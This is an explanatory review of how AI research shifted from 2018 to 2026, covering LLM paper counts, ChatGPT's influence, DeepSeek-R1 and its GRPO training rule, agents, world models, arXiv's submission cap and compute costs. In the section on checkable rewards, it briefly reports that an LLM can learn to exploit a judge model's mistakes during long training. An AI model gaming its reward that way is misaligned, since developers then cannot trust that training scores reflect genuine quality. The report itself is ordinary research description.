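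They first advise researchers without a large budget to work on efficiency, since an algorithm that saves computation on cheap hardware will usually save it on expensive hardware too. They also recommend problems for which little data exists. Machine translation is still impossible for most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, and even good translation may not be enough. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India told Quanta Magazine about early plans to have models work in English and translate the results. Bali pointed out that a maths problem about dividing a key lime pie makes little sense to most people in India, even in perfect Hindi.

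Researchers can also work on evaluation. People who give a text one overall score tend to reward fluent writing over accurate writing, so Saphra and colleagues prefer to measure whether a model helps someone do a job. For example, translation researchers have counted the corrections a human translator has to make, or asked readers to answer questions using only the translation.

Finally, they encourage speculative work that might suit future hardware, though the history they recount shows how risky this is. Some early experiments with neural networks became the basis of modern translation, but years of attempts to add grammar and meaning to statistical translation systems had no lasting effect.

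### Who started writing about language models

In *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research*, Movva, Balachandar and colleagues (2023) counted the people who moved into language model research. They began with 418,000 computer science and statistics papers posted to the preprint server arXiv between January 2018 and 7 September 2023. They kept the 16,979 whose title or abstract contained "language model", "foundation model" or one of ten model names, including BERT, ChatGPT and LLaMA. They left out names such as Claude and OPT, which matched too many unrelated papers. One of them checked 169 of the selected papers and found 153 definitely relevant, 15 somewhat relevant and one irrelevant. Few papers were included by mistake, but this check does not measure how many relevant papers the keywords missed.

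Authors counted as new if they had never co-written a paper in arXiv's language section. In 2023, 49.5% of first authors on LLM papers were new, up from 41% in 2022. Among last authors, who are usually senior, the share rose from 29% to 39%. The proportion of new authors had last been this high in 2018, when BERT was released.

Only 57% of the new first authors had posted an earlier paper, although the paper's abstract describes the new first authors as coming from other fields of computer science. Of all first authors in 2023, therefore, about 28% came from another field and 21%, many of them probably students, had no earlier papers. The figures are approximate because Movva and colleagues matched authors by name, and people change their names or share them.

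Most of the newcomers seem to have brought language models into their own subjects instead of becoming language researchers. About half of their earlier papers were on computer vision or general machine learning. They posted 39% of their 2023 LLM papers in the language section, compared with 66% for experienced authors, and were more likely to write about images, software, security or society.

The Computers and Society section had the largest relative increase in its share of LLM papers, from 0.8% before 2023 to 16% in 2023. Many of these papers discussed what ChatGPT would mean for education, ethics or law. The language section had the smallest relative increase, from 29% to 55%, because its share was already high.

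#### Did companies publish less?

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta together accounted for 19.3% of LLM papers before 2023 and 13.0% in 2023. Google's share fell from 6.7% to 3.8%. The ten institutions that gained most were all in Asia, and their combined share rose from 9.1% to 16.4%. The combined share of the top ten American universities barely changed.

The four companies' share of LLM papers probably fell mainly because so many other people had started writing them. Movva and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that the companies were publishing less, perhaps because of secrecy. But the topic figures in their paper imply that about 6,400 of the 16,979 papers date from 2023, which would mean that the four companies posted about three times as many LLM papers a month that year as they had on average from 2018 to 2022. They may still have posted fewer a month than in 2022. They also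 remained influential, since 30 of the 50 most cited LLM papers of 2023 had at least one author from industry.

### How fast the number of papers grew

Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, count LLM papers by year from before GPT-3 until two years after ChatGPT. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, to identify LLM papers from the titles and abstracts of 168,331 papers from 77 computer science conferences.

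| Year | LLM papers | Growth on previous year | Released that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 503 | – | GPT-2 |
| 2020 | 1,105 | 120% | GPT-3 |
| 2021 | 1,595 | 44% | – |
| 2022 | 2,027 | 27% | ChatGPT, on 30 November |
| 2023 | 3,854 | 90% | LLaMA and GPT-4 |
| 2024 | 7,109 | 84% | – |

Growth in LLM papers had been slowing for two years before it suddenly sped up. If it had stayed at 27% a year, there would have been about 3,300 papers in 2024, or about 4,200 at the 2021 rate of 44%. By this rough calculation, something that happened in late 2022 or afterwards accounted for 41% to 54% of the 2024 papers. Conferences also grew faster, which explains part of the acceleration but not all of it. The five that Khanbayov and Kurban follow accepted 11% more papers in 2022 and 39% more in 2023.

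At those five conferences, the number of papers with a language model among their keywords rose from fewer than 340 in 2022 (under 4% of the total) to 944 in 2023 (7.8%) and 3,720 in 2025 (18.8%).

Publication delay makes the early part of this rise look smaller than it was. Submissions for ICLR and CVPR 2023 closed before ChatGPT came out, and those for ACL and ICML closed in January 2023, less than two months after. Of the five conferences, only NeurIPS had a deadline late enough for authors to have several months to react. 2024 was therefore the first full year of conference papers written after ChatGPT.

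Computer vision shows a large increase too, but its size depends on what is counted. Lin counted vision-language models and LLMs together and found that they rose from 16% of abstracts in 2023 to 40% in 2025. At CVPR the 2025 figure was 39.5%, or about 1,130 papers. Khanbayov and Kurban found only about 70 CVPR papers that year under the label "vision-language models". Keywords miss papers that mention a subject only in the abstract, as they did for diffusion, and Khanbayov and Kurban also split related work among several labels. The gap may also mean that many more vision researchers use language models than study them.

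### What lost share and what only grew more slowly

At ACL, the number of papers labelled "large language models" rose from 5 in 2022 to 447 in 2025. Machine translation had peaked at 64 papers in 2019 and stayed roughly flat after 2022, while the conference nearly tripled in size. According to Khanbayov and Kurban, the number of papers on some narrower subjects levelled off or fell, including grammatical error correction and coreference resolution (working out which words refer to the same person or thing).

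In machine learning more broadly, many subjects kept growing but lost share. The five conferences accepted 2.3 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. In that period, contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones, never exceeded 2.1 times its 2022 count. Offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded data instead of live trial and error, reached only 1.6 times. Lin also finds falling shares for learning without labels and for networks that process graphs, and suggests that such methods may have become parts of larger systems instead of subjects studied on their own.

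Some topics within LLM research also lost share. The topic that Movva and colleagues call "BERT & Embeddings" fell from 7.7% of LLM papers to 2.2% in 2023, and speech recognition fell from 5.6% to 2.4%. Even research on dialogue lost share in the year after ChatGPT came out. But researchers were posting about 4.5 times as many LLM papers a month as they had on average in the previous five years. Of the 40 topics, the BERT topic lost the largest proportion of its share, but it still had slightly more papers a month than its earlier average. It may have had fewer than in 2022, when work on BERT was well established.

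#### Vision had more of the fastest-growing topics

In *How Does Research Evolve?*, Muntakim, Khan and colleagues (2026) grouped 32,559 papers from NLP, machine learning and vision conferences into topics by the similarity of their abstracts. For each topic, they divided the number of papers from 2022 to 2024 by the number from 2019 to 2021. Seven of the ten fastest-growing topics were in vision, which seems inconsistent with a rush into language. Diffusion models led these seven with a ratio of 2.70, compared with 2.39 for the LLM topic. The five topics that declined most were all in machine learning, including fairness theory at 0.58 and offline reinforcement learning at 0.65.

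These ratios cannot show researchers moving between fields, because the sample aims for about 1,500 papers per field per year, regardless of how many the field produced. All the machine learning papers come from NeurIPS, which accepted 76% more papers in the second period than in the first. Because the sample stayed nearly the same size, a topic with a ratio of 0.65 could still have had a small increase in its actual number of papers. That would explain why offline reinforcement learning declines here but grows in Khanbayov and Kurban's data.

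The second period also includes 2022, when nearly all the papers predated ChatGPT, and a paper that combines images with an LLM may well fall under a vision topic. So the finding is consistent with the move into language models, but it is better evidence that vision research itself was changing quickly, partly because of diffusion models.

Muntakim and colleagues also measured how often each field cites the others. For papers in field $a$ citing papers in field $b$, they calculated

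$$r_{ab} = \frac{O_{ab}}{E_{ab}}$$

where $O_{ab}$ is the observed number of citations and $E_{ab}$ is the number expected if authors picked papers from the collection at random. From 2022 to 2024, each field cited itself about twice as often as expected. Vision papers cited NLP papers at only 0.11 times the expected rate, and NLP papers cited vision papers at 0.06 times. Vision researchers may have adopted language models without reading much of the research from NLP conferences. The collection leaves out company reports and preprints, however, which is how many people first learned about LLMs.

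### How much of the jump is renaming

Some papers about "large language models" would have existed anyway under another name. At ACL, the label "pre-trained language models" peaked in 2021, and Khanbayov and Kurban think "large language models" then absorbed it.

For *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs* (2024), Zhu and Rzeszotarski searched the main text of 7,650 papers from ten NLP conferences between 2020 and 2023 to find out what researchers meant by "language model". They looked for that term and the abbreviations LLM and PLM (pretrained language model). The table gives their results for EMNLP.

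| Conference | Papers | Papers that mention language models | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMNLP 2020 | 750 | 337 | 45% |
| EMNLP 2021 | 846 | 454 | 54% |
| EMNLP 2022 | 827 | 571 | 69% |
| EMNLP 2023 | 1,047 | 877 | 84% |

The share rose by 15 percentage points in 2022 and by another 15 in 2023, and authors had submitted the 2022 papers months before ChatGPT was released. Language researchers were already taking up language models quickly, and the release did not noticeably speed this up. The keyword counts miss most of this earlier growth. ACL 2022 alone had 407 papers that mention language models, more than Khanbayov and Kurban found at five conferences that year.

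What changed after 2021 was how much authors wrote about language models. The average paper at ACL 2020 used one of the terms 4.29 times. If authors who mentioned language models had kept doing so at the same rate, the average at a later conference $c$ would depend only on the share of papers that mention them:

$$\hat{N}_c = 4.29 \times \frac{s_c}{s_0}$$

Here $s_c$ is the share at that conference and $s_0$ is the share at ACL 2020. The prediction was within 10% of the real average for the first five conferences, but at EMNLP 2023 the real average was 168% higher than predicted, or about 27 mentions per paper instead of 10. Authors named specific models no more often than before, so the increase came from general statements about language models. Zhu and Rzeszotarski think authors may have been eager to use a fashionable term, or may have grown more comfortable treating the models as a group.

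Still, many researchers had changed models. BERT and its descendants accounted for 55% of the model names at EMNLP 2020 and 25% at EMNLP 2023, while the GPT family rose from 5% to 30%. The change was largest in the quarter of papers that used the general terms most, where BERT's share fell from 56% to 19%. In the quarter that used them least, BERT's share stayed above 40%. Researchers who needed a text classifier for some other purpose often had no reason to replace BERT.

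Renaming and greater emphasis therefore explain a good part of the jump in keywords at NLP conferences, but they explain much less elsewhere. Movva and colleagues included "language model" and "BERT" in their search terms from the start, so an author who began calling the same work "LLM research" would not have raised their count. The share of LLM papers in Computers and Society still rose from 0.8% to 16%.

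### What ChatGPT added to GPT-3

GPT-3 had impressed the researchers who tried it in 2020, but many in NLP looked down on work with a private, paid model. The number of LLM papers grew by 83% in the next two years, and by 251% in the two years after ChatGPT's release.

One difference was instruction training. People write good answers for the LLM to imitate, then rank several of its own answers. A second model learns to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning adjusts the LLM to produce answers that the second model predicts people would rank highly. The trained LLM is much more likely to answer a question instead of just continuing the text.

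OpenAI had offered GPT-3 models trained to follow instructions to paying customers since January 2022, but the researchers in the interviews date the upheaval to ChatGPT. Because papers take months to appear, some of the growth in 2023 may be a late response to those earlier models. Instruction training was probably necessary for ChatGPT's success, but not enough to cause the rush by itself.

The free chat page seems to have mattered more, especially outside NLP. The fastest-growing topic in LLM research was applications of LLMs and ChatGPT, which rose from 0.9% of papers before 2023 to 7.2% in 2023. To test whether ChatGPT could pass an exam, a lecturer needed a web browser but no knowledge of transformers. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria told Quanta Magazine that the barrier to entry had fallen because so much research consisted of prodding the models. It had also risen, because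 experiments on the models' inner workings required a lot of computing power.

Publicity gave people a reason to do this work, because readers, reviewers and university administrators had all heard of ChatGPT. But none of these studies measures publicity, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the chat page, since people talked about ChatGPT largely because they could try it. The best evidence that publicity had its own effect is that growth was fastest in the section on society, where public interest was itself a good reason to write a paper.

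Li, Dinh and colleagues (2024), in *Academic collaboration on large language model studies increases overall*, attempted a more formal test of ChatGPT's effect. They compared 59,293 LLM papers with random samples of machine learning papers and of papers from other fields, before and after the release. Their outcome $H$ is the variety of institutions or departments among a paper's authors:

$$H = \beta_0 + \beta_1 L + \beta_2 P + \beta_3 (L \times P) + e$$

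$L$ is 1 for LLM papers, $P$ is 1 after the release, and $e$ is the unexplained remainder. The main coefficient, $\beta_3$, is the extra change among LLM papers, and it was positive and statistically significant in several fields, including computer science and social science.

This fits the arrival of people from many departments, but it does not prove that ChatGPT made anyone collaborate more widely, because mostly different people wrote LLM papers before and after the release. The method also counts everything that happened to LLM research from December 2022 onwards as an effect of ChatGPT, although two other important releases soon followed. Meta gave researchers access to LLaMA's weights in February 2023, and OpenAI released GPT-4 in March.

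The models named in EMNLP 2023 papers suggest that neither LLaMA nor GPT-4 started the rush into language models, although both may have encouraged researchers who were already moving. Submissions closed in June, a few months after both models were released. Zhu and Rzeszotarski found that the GPT family made up 30% of model mentions, and that 71% of those were to GPT-3 models. GPT-4 shared the remaining GPT mentions with GPT-2 and others, so it accounted for less than 9% of all model mentions. LLaMA made up 7%.

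Open weights probably became more important later, at least in vision. Among the vision-language abstracts that Lin studied, the share naming LLaVA, which connects an image encoder to an open-weight LLM, rose from 0.1% in 2023 to 2.7% in 2025. The share mentioning adapters, small add-ons that let a researcher retrain a large model with little compute, rose from 1.3% to 4.1%. Both kinds of work usually require a model's weights, which a chat page does not provide. But closed models also helped researchers develop open ones. GPT-4 wrote the conversations used to train LLaVA, and Beltagy said that the Allen Institute began planning its own models right after ChatGPT revealed how far ahead OpenAI was. The institute released the fully open OLMo in 2024.

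## Reasoning models, agents and world models since 2025

At the end of 2024, the leading reasoning model was OpenAI's o1. OpenAI had not released the model's weights or explained its training in enough detail for anyone to copy it. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on reasoning tasks, and published its weights and a paper on how to train such a model. By the middle of the year, reinforcement learning had become the leading subject among the papers that Hugging Face users recommended to each other.

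### DeepSeek-R1

Developers had often taught LLMs to reason by having them imitate worked solutions that people had written. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek's researchers trained a pretrained LLM to reason without showing it any examples of good reasoning. They gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and asked it to write out its reasoning and then its answer. A program checked the answer against the known solution or ran the code on test cases. The model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for using the right format.

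The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. It scored 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of its 16 answers to each problem. The last two scores were above the average for human competitors. During training, its answers also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although the researchers did not reward any of these behaviors.

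R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, the researchers added thousands of readable examples and further rounds of training, some of which used rewards from models that predict which answers people prefer. The score on AIME, a mathematics competition, hardly changed, reaching 79.8%. But on ArenaHard, where another LLM judges replies to general requests, the score rose from 53.6 to 92.3. Rewards for checkable answers had already produced nearly all of R1's skill at competition mathematics, but much less of its skill at handling general requests.

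### How GRPO works

DeepSeek's training rule is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question $G$ times, and the program gives each answer $o_i$ a reward $r_i$. GRPO then computes an advantage, which measures how much better an answer was than the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model answers four times and earns rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes the two correct answers a little more likely and the two wrong ones a little less likely, by maximising

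$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_i\Big)\right]$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The clip function keeps this ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, which removes the benefit of changing the model a lot in response to one batch of answers. The term $D_i$ measures how much the model differs from an earlier version, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for that difference.

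DeepSeek used 16 answers per question. If only one of the 16 is right, that answer gets an advantage of about +3.9 and each wrong answer gets about −0.26. If 15 are right, each of them gets only about +0.26. A rare success on a hard question has far more influence than a routine success on an easy one. If all 16 answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so good training problems are ones that the current model solves some of the time. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant of GRPO that keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

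The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), also compares each reward with an expected value, but it trains a second network to predict that value. This network is usually about as large as the LLM, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to predict from a half-written solution whether the final answer will be right. GRPO instead uses the group's average reward, which takes almost no extra computation once the answers have been generated.

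### Why so many researchers followed

*DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO in February 2024, eleven months before R1 came out, and used it to raise a small language model's scores by about four to six points on four mathematics benchmarks. Reinforcement learning researchers were slow to adopt it. In mid-2024, training on human feedback was still a prominent method, appearing in about 25% of the reinforcement learning papers that *Paper Espresso* tracks. By early 2025, GRPO appeared in about 65% of them.

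The rush of research that followed DeepSeek's R1 is better evidence for the effect of open release than Stable Diffusion is. GRPO had been public for almost a year, but with only a modest result, and o1 had shown an impressive result that outsiders could not reproduce. R1 combined a public method with an impressive result. However, o1 preceded R1 by only a few months, so some of the work from early 2025 may have started as a response to o1.

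R1 was unusually easy to build on. The full model has 671 billion parameters, too many for most university groups to train, but *DeepSeek-R1* came with six smaller models, the smallest with 1.5 billion. DeepSeek made these by training the open-weight models Qwen and Llama on R1's output. The paper also gave the settings for the reinforcement learning, down to the number of questions in each training step. Because a program checked the answers, a student with a collection of solved mathematics problems could run a similar experiment without paying anyone to rate the model's replies.

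According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, R1 had been downloaded 10.9 million times by September 2025, making it the most popular open-weight model on Hugging Face. DeepSeek said the reasoning training cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the underlying LLM. People who downloaded the weights didn't have to pay for either.

After R1's release, media reports suggested that OpenAI's researchers suspected DeepSeek of training it on output from OpenAI's models. If so, DeepSeek's recipe would have left out an essential ingredient and been much less useful. DeepSeek did not publish its training data, but its researchers told the referees for the journal *Nature* that R1 had not copied OpenAI's reasoning examples. They acknowledged that the web pages used in pretraining included AI-written text. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the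 referees, could not be completely sure, but thought that other laboratories' replication attempts showed that the method worked without such copying.

Tunstall said that R1 had "kick-started a revolution", and Huan Sun of Ohio State University thought it might have inspired almost all of that year's reinforcement learning work on LLMs. Tunstall's employer depends on people sharing open models, so he is not neutral about their importance, but the timing supports his claim. Publicity may also have contributed, since R1's release sent the American stock market down sharply and few researchers can have missed it.

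### From human ratings to checkable answers

The upvoted papers in *Paper Espresso* come from a daily list on Hugging Face that covers 2% to 3% of papers on arXiv. From May 2023 to April 2026, Google's Gemini labelled each paper's topics and picked out four to six technical keywords. The shift from human feedback to GRPO is a change in these keywords.

The 65% figure probably exaggerates how far the whole field moved. Hugging Face users like to download and try models, so they may favour the kind of paper that R1 made possible. It is also impossible to tell from a keyword whether a paper studies GRPO or just uses it to train a model for something else. The reinforcement learning label appears alongside the LLM label on 215 papers, vision-language models on 152 and mathematical reasoning on 123, which suggests that many researchers use reinforcement learning as a tool.

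At the five conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban follow, reinforcement learning's share of papers was only slightly higher in 2025 than in 2017. Most of the 2025 papers were submitted too early to be a response to R1. ICLR and CVPR had closed submissions in autumn 2024, and ICML and ACL closed within a month of R1's release. Only the NeurIPS deadline, in May, left authors several months to react. Even with later deadlines, counts by topic would miss much of the change, because a researcher who replaces human ratings with GRPO is still writing about reinforcement learning.

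The counts also don't show whether reinforcement learning specialists took up language models or language researchers learned reinforcement learning. Khanbayov and Kurban think that work on LLMs caused a second wave of growth in reinforcement learning during 2024 and 2025, which fits either explanation.

Checkable rewards also influence which problems people study, and they suit mathematics and programming well. For essays or advice, developers need another model to act as judge, and DeepSeek found that an LLM can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes during long training. It therefore used such judges only briefly, and described reinforcement learning on tasks without a reliable check as an unsolved problem. An automatic check makes a subject easier to publish on, which attracts researchers, much as ImageNet drew people toward image classification. By September 2025, according to Tunstall,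 researchers were trying to extend R1's methods beyond mathematics and code. Safety researchers were also interested in reasoning models, because they could monitor the reasoning that the models wrote out.

### Agents, world models and robots

R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator. It was also only slightly better than DeepSeek's ordinary LLM at software engineering, because the tests were so slow to run that the researchers did little reinforcement learning on those tasks. They expected tool use to be fairly easy to add, since a developer can build an environment in which the model calls tools and earns a reward for completing the task. Much of the research on agents uses this approach.

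The table shows some of the fastest-growing keywords in Khanbayov and Kurban's data.

| Keyword | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | not yet listed | 47 | 216 |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | 1 | 22 | 97 |
| Video generation | 4 | 20 | 84 |
| Agent / LLM agents | 1 | 12 | 51 |
| State space model | 3 | 11 | 42 |
| World model | 4 | 10 | 40 |

In retrieval-augmented generation, an LLM looks up relevant passages before it answers. State space models are an alternative to the transformer. They carry a compact summary forward through a text instead of comparing every pair of tokens, so the computation they need grows only in proportion to the text's length.

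In 2019, Dotan and Milli were already describing efforts to teach neural networks to reason, so reasoning cannot have been new to these conferences in 2024. The table shows when "reasoning" came into use as a keyword in its own right. The growth itself looks real, because *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* groups papers by meaning and also finds more than 200 on LLM reasoning in 2025. The figure for agents is probably too low. Khanbayov and Kurban count more than 150 papers when they combine four overlapping labels, including "agents" and "multi-agent system".

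Readers seem even more interested in agents than authors are. In the *Paper Espresso* data, the median paper on agents that operate a computer has 38 upvotes, compared with 14 for papers overall.

A world model predicts how an environment will change, given its current state and a proposed action. An agent with a good world model can test a plan in simulation before acting. Reinforcement learning researchers have pursued this idea for years, and video generators have renewed interest in it, because a program that produces realistic video has to predict how a scene will change. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink", and outputs movements for a robot. Developers usually start from a pretrained vision-language model, so robotics researchers can now build on work from language and vision, as vision researchers built on language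 research when they adopted transformers.

*Paper Espresso* classifies both world models and vision-language-action models as newly emerging topics. A topic older than eight months qualifies only if it has fewer than 200 papers and over 60% of them date from the last eight months. The growth of the Hugging Face list cannot explain such a high proportion, because even eight months at its peak of 923 papers a month would contain only 55% of the 13,388 papers. Both topics were therefore gaining share, at least among Hugging Face users, but were still small.

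### Do topics fade within a month?

*Paper Espresso* also concludes that topics "peak slowly but fade fast". Among topics with at least 15 papers spread over at least four months, the median topic takes eight months to reach its largest monthly share. Its half-life, the time its share then takes to fall to half of that peak, is one month.

Chance alone could produce this result. Imagine a topic that never becomes more or less popular and averages two papers a month. If papers arrive independently, the number in a month, $X$, follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of four or more is

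$$P(X\ge 4)=1-e^{-2}\left(1+2+\frac{2^2}{2}+\frac{2^3}{6}\right)\approx 0.14$$

The probability of at least one such month in a year is $1-(1-0.14)^{12}$, or about 84%. In the month after a peak of four, the topic has about a two-in-three chance of getting two papers or fewer. It would then appear to have lost half its prominence in a month, although interest in it has not changed. This imaginary topic, with 24 papers a year, passes the 15-paper minimum. Many real topics must be smaller and therefore noisier.

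Chance could also explain the slow rise. If a topic's popularity is constant, its best month is equally likely to come at any point. On average, it would peak about halfway through the observation period, which is eight months for 16 months of data.

The same problem affects how *Paper Espresso* sorts topics into phases based on the consultancy Gartner's "hype cycle" for new technologies. The method compares a topic's average share over the latest three months with its best month. A steady topic that averages two papers a month and once had five would be at 40% of its peak and, with no upward trend, would be placed in the "trough of disillusionment".

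The numbers are more reliable for large topics. The LLM label averages about 52 papers a month, with chance variation of roughly seven either way, so chance alone would almost never halve it. *Paper Espresso* also puts LLMs, vision-language models and diffusion models in the trough, meaning each has fallen below three quarters of its peak share. These declines in share are real, though the number of papers on each topic was still growing.

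Some small topics may well fade quickly, but the half-lives do not show this. A better test would average the counts over several months, or compare the real topics with simulated ones whose popularity stays constant. Conference data suggest that fading usually takes much longer. ACL, for example, was still steadily publishing machine translation papers six years after the topic peaked there.

### Predicting the next surge

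Khanbayov and Kurban tried to find out whether a topic's early paper counts show that it is about to take off. They flagged a keyword in 2022 if it met four criteria:

- It had first reached three papers a year within the previous three years.
- It had grown at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years.
- It had appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
- It had between 5 and 300 papers a year.

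A topic counted as having surged if it had at least three times as many papers in some year from 2023 to 2025 as in 2022. The test covered the 223 keywords with at least ten papers in 2022.

| | Surged | Did not surge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged in 2022 | 19 | 52 | 71 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 141 | 152 |
| All topics | 30 | 193 | 223 |

The criteria flagged 19 of the 30 topics that surged, or 63%. Of the 71 flagged topics, 27% surged, compared with 13.5% of all topics and 7% of unflagged topics. A flag is therefore informative, but a student who chose a flagged topic expecting it to surge would have been wrong almost three times out of four.

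The test was not fully independent of its outcome. Khanbayov and Kurban set the thresholds using data from 2017 to 2021, but they chose the criteria after studying five past surges, three of which (LLMs, diffusion models and Gaussian splatting) took place mostly in the test years. The effect on the score is probably moderate. If six of the 19 successes were singular and plural spellings of LLMs, diffusion models and neural radiance fields, then without them 13 of 65 flagged topics (20%) would have surged, against 11% of all the remaining topics. Excluding those six would not, however, remove the advantage of having seen some of the surges before choosing the criteria.

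The definition of a surge is also less demanding than it sounds. Khanbayov and Kurban say that it does not depend on how fast the field is growing, but the conferences accepted 2.27 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so a topic's paper count could triple while its share of papers rose by only a third. Federated learning, in which many devices train a model without pooling their data, counts as a failed prediction because it grew only 2.5-fold, although its share also rose slightly.

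A bigger weakness is that the test looks only for new terms, so it misses revivals. Two of the surges it missed were in interpretability, where the number of papers grew 4.4-fold, and generative models, where it grew 4.8-fold. Both keywords were too old to be flagged. The test would also have missed the revival of neural networks in 2012, which began the largest movement since then, because researchers had been publishing on them for decades.

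### The 2026 conferences

The four criteria flag 126 topics in the 2025 data. If the earlier success rate holds, about 34 of them will surge. Khanbayov and Kurban expect reasoning to reach at least 500 papers a year by 2026 or 2027 and retrieval-augmented generation to become a top-ten topic by 2026. They also expect research on agents to surge in 2026 and 2027, and research on world models to surge in 2025 or 2026.

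The conferences have grown so much that some of these predictions could come true without any further shift in attention. ICLR accepted 5,357 papers in 2026, up from 3,704 in 2025. ICML accepted 6,352 (Xu, 2026, *ICML 2026 Review*), up from 3,260 (Paper Copilot, *ICML 2025 Venue Overview*). Together they grew by 68%. If all five conferences grew at that rate and reasoning kept its 2025 share, there would be about 360 reasoning papers in 2026. To reach 500, reasoning's share would have to rise by a little under 40%.

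Topic counts for 2026 are still too rough to settle the question. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview* ranks "Large Language Models" first among keywords, with 1,053 papers, and reinforcement learning second. The site appears to include rejected and withdrawn submissions, of which ICLR had more than 14,000, so the 1,053 figure is not comparable with Khanbayov and Kurban's counts of accepted papers.

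The site also treats different spellings as different topics. For ICML 2025 it lists "Large Language Models" with 132 papers, the lower-case version with 75, the singular with 59 and "LLM" with 58. Together these cover at most 324 papers, about two and a half times the top entry. The ICLR 2026 ranking is consistent with continued interest in training LLMs by reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning was already a leading subject at ICLR before LLMs arrived.

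Workshops give an earlier but rougher indication, because organisers propose them on subjects they expect to be popular. ICML received 247 workshop proposals for 2026, up from about 150, and had room for 44. The NeurIPS (2026) programme includes workshops on conversational agents, world modelling and checking the work of "AI scientists". These titles show that agents and world models interest enough people for a workshop, but not how many papers will follow. Testing the predictions properly requires keyword counts from all five conferences, with variant spellings merged.

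### Paper counts when AI helps to write the papers

Some of the growth in 2026 reflects faster writing. Monthly submissions to arXiv took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then almost doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) explains that one person could once produce only so many papers in practice, and volunteer moderators only had to restrain the few who went far beyond that limit. AI tools have removed it. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

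On 1 October 2026, arXiv therefore temporarily limited everyone to two submissions a month while it works out new rules and improves its moderation. Rejected papers count toward the limit. The cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by having different co-authors submit. Submissions still rose in the first month, to a record 42,152 (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026). One month is too short to judge the cap, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it.

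Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the pace of published science to how much time volunteer moderators have, rather than to how much science people are doing. Researchers who use AI to run analyses overnight can get from one result to the next in days, and Avasthi regards this as legitimate human science. On this view, some of the extra papers represent extra research, though clearly not all of them do. 闻乐 (2026), writing for the Chinese technology site QbitAI, describes arXiv's complaints about "thin" papers with little content and "salami" papers, which divide one piece of work into several. If a group splits one study of agents into three papers, counting papers makes it look like three times as much research on agents.

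Using shares instead of raw numbers solves this problem only if AI speeds up every subject equally, which is unlikely. An experiment that only prompts a language model can run unattended, while one that involves a robot or a hospital still takes as long as it did before. Submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in two years, while the total doubled. Some of that increase must come from people moving into the subject and some from the same people writing more, but the totals do not show how much comes from each.

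Peer review removes some of the weakest papers. ICLR's programme chairs checked suspicious references by hand and rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference (ICLR, 2026). But conferences still accept more papers when they receive more. In 2026, ICLR accepted 45% more papers than the year before, even though its acceptance rate fell from 32% to 27%.

Rule changes will also distort the counts. Before the cap, arXiv had begun to require peer review for review articles and position papers in computer science, as The Decoder reported. A study that uses preprints to track a topic through these changes may mistake the effect of a new rule for a loss of interest. Counting distinct authors, as Movva and colleagues did for LLMs, should be more reliable, because AI tools increase the number of papers per person more easily than the number of people. But the same tools also help outsiders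 write a first paper on a subject they may never return to, so author counts are imperfect too.

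## Computing costs, companies and funders, 2018 to 2026

Leading models have become far more expensive to train. According to Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024), Google spent less than $1,000 on building its first transformer in 2017 and almost $200 million on Gemini Ultra in 2023. Hardly any university groups could afford to build Gemini Ultra. Researchers who cannot train a leading model have to work on one that somebody else has trained, so their choice of model family depends on what companies build and release.

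### The price of a training run

Epoch AI estimated the cost of training 45 models, each among the top ten for training computation when it came out. Its main method adds the cost of electricity for the final training run to the value that the chips and servers lost during it. By this measure, costs grew 2.4-fold a year. Estimates that use cloud rental prices are about twice as high on average, and probably overstate the cost for a company that owns its chips.

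The cost of the most expensive training run seems to have grown slightly more slowly since 2023. Dror Poleg's chart of Epoch's data, in 2023 dollars, shows the record rising from under a million dollars a decade ago to hundreds of millions by July 2026. It has grown about tenfold since GPT-4 came out in 2023, or roughly twofold a year. The database has cost estimates for only some models, so the true record may be higher.

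To convert computation into dollars, Epoch AI uses the formula

$$\text{cost} = \frac{C}{F\times u\times 3600}\times p$$

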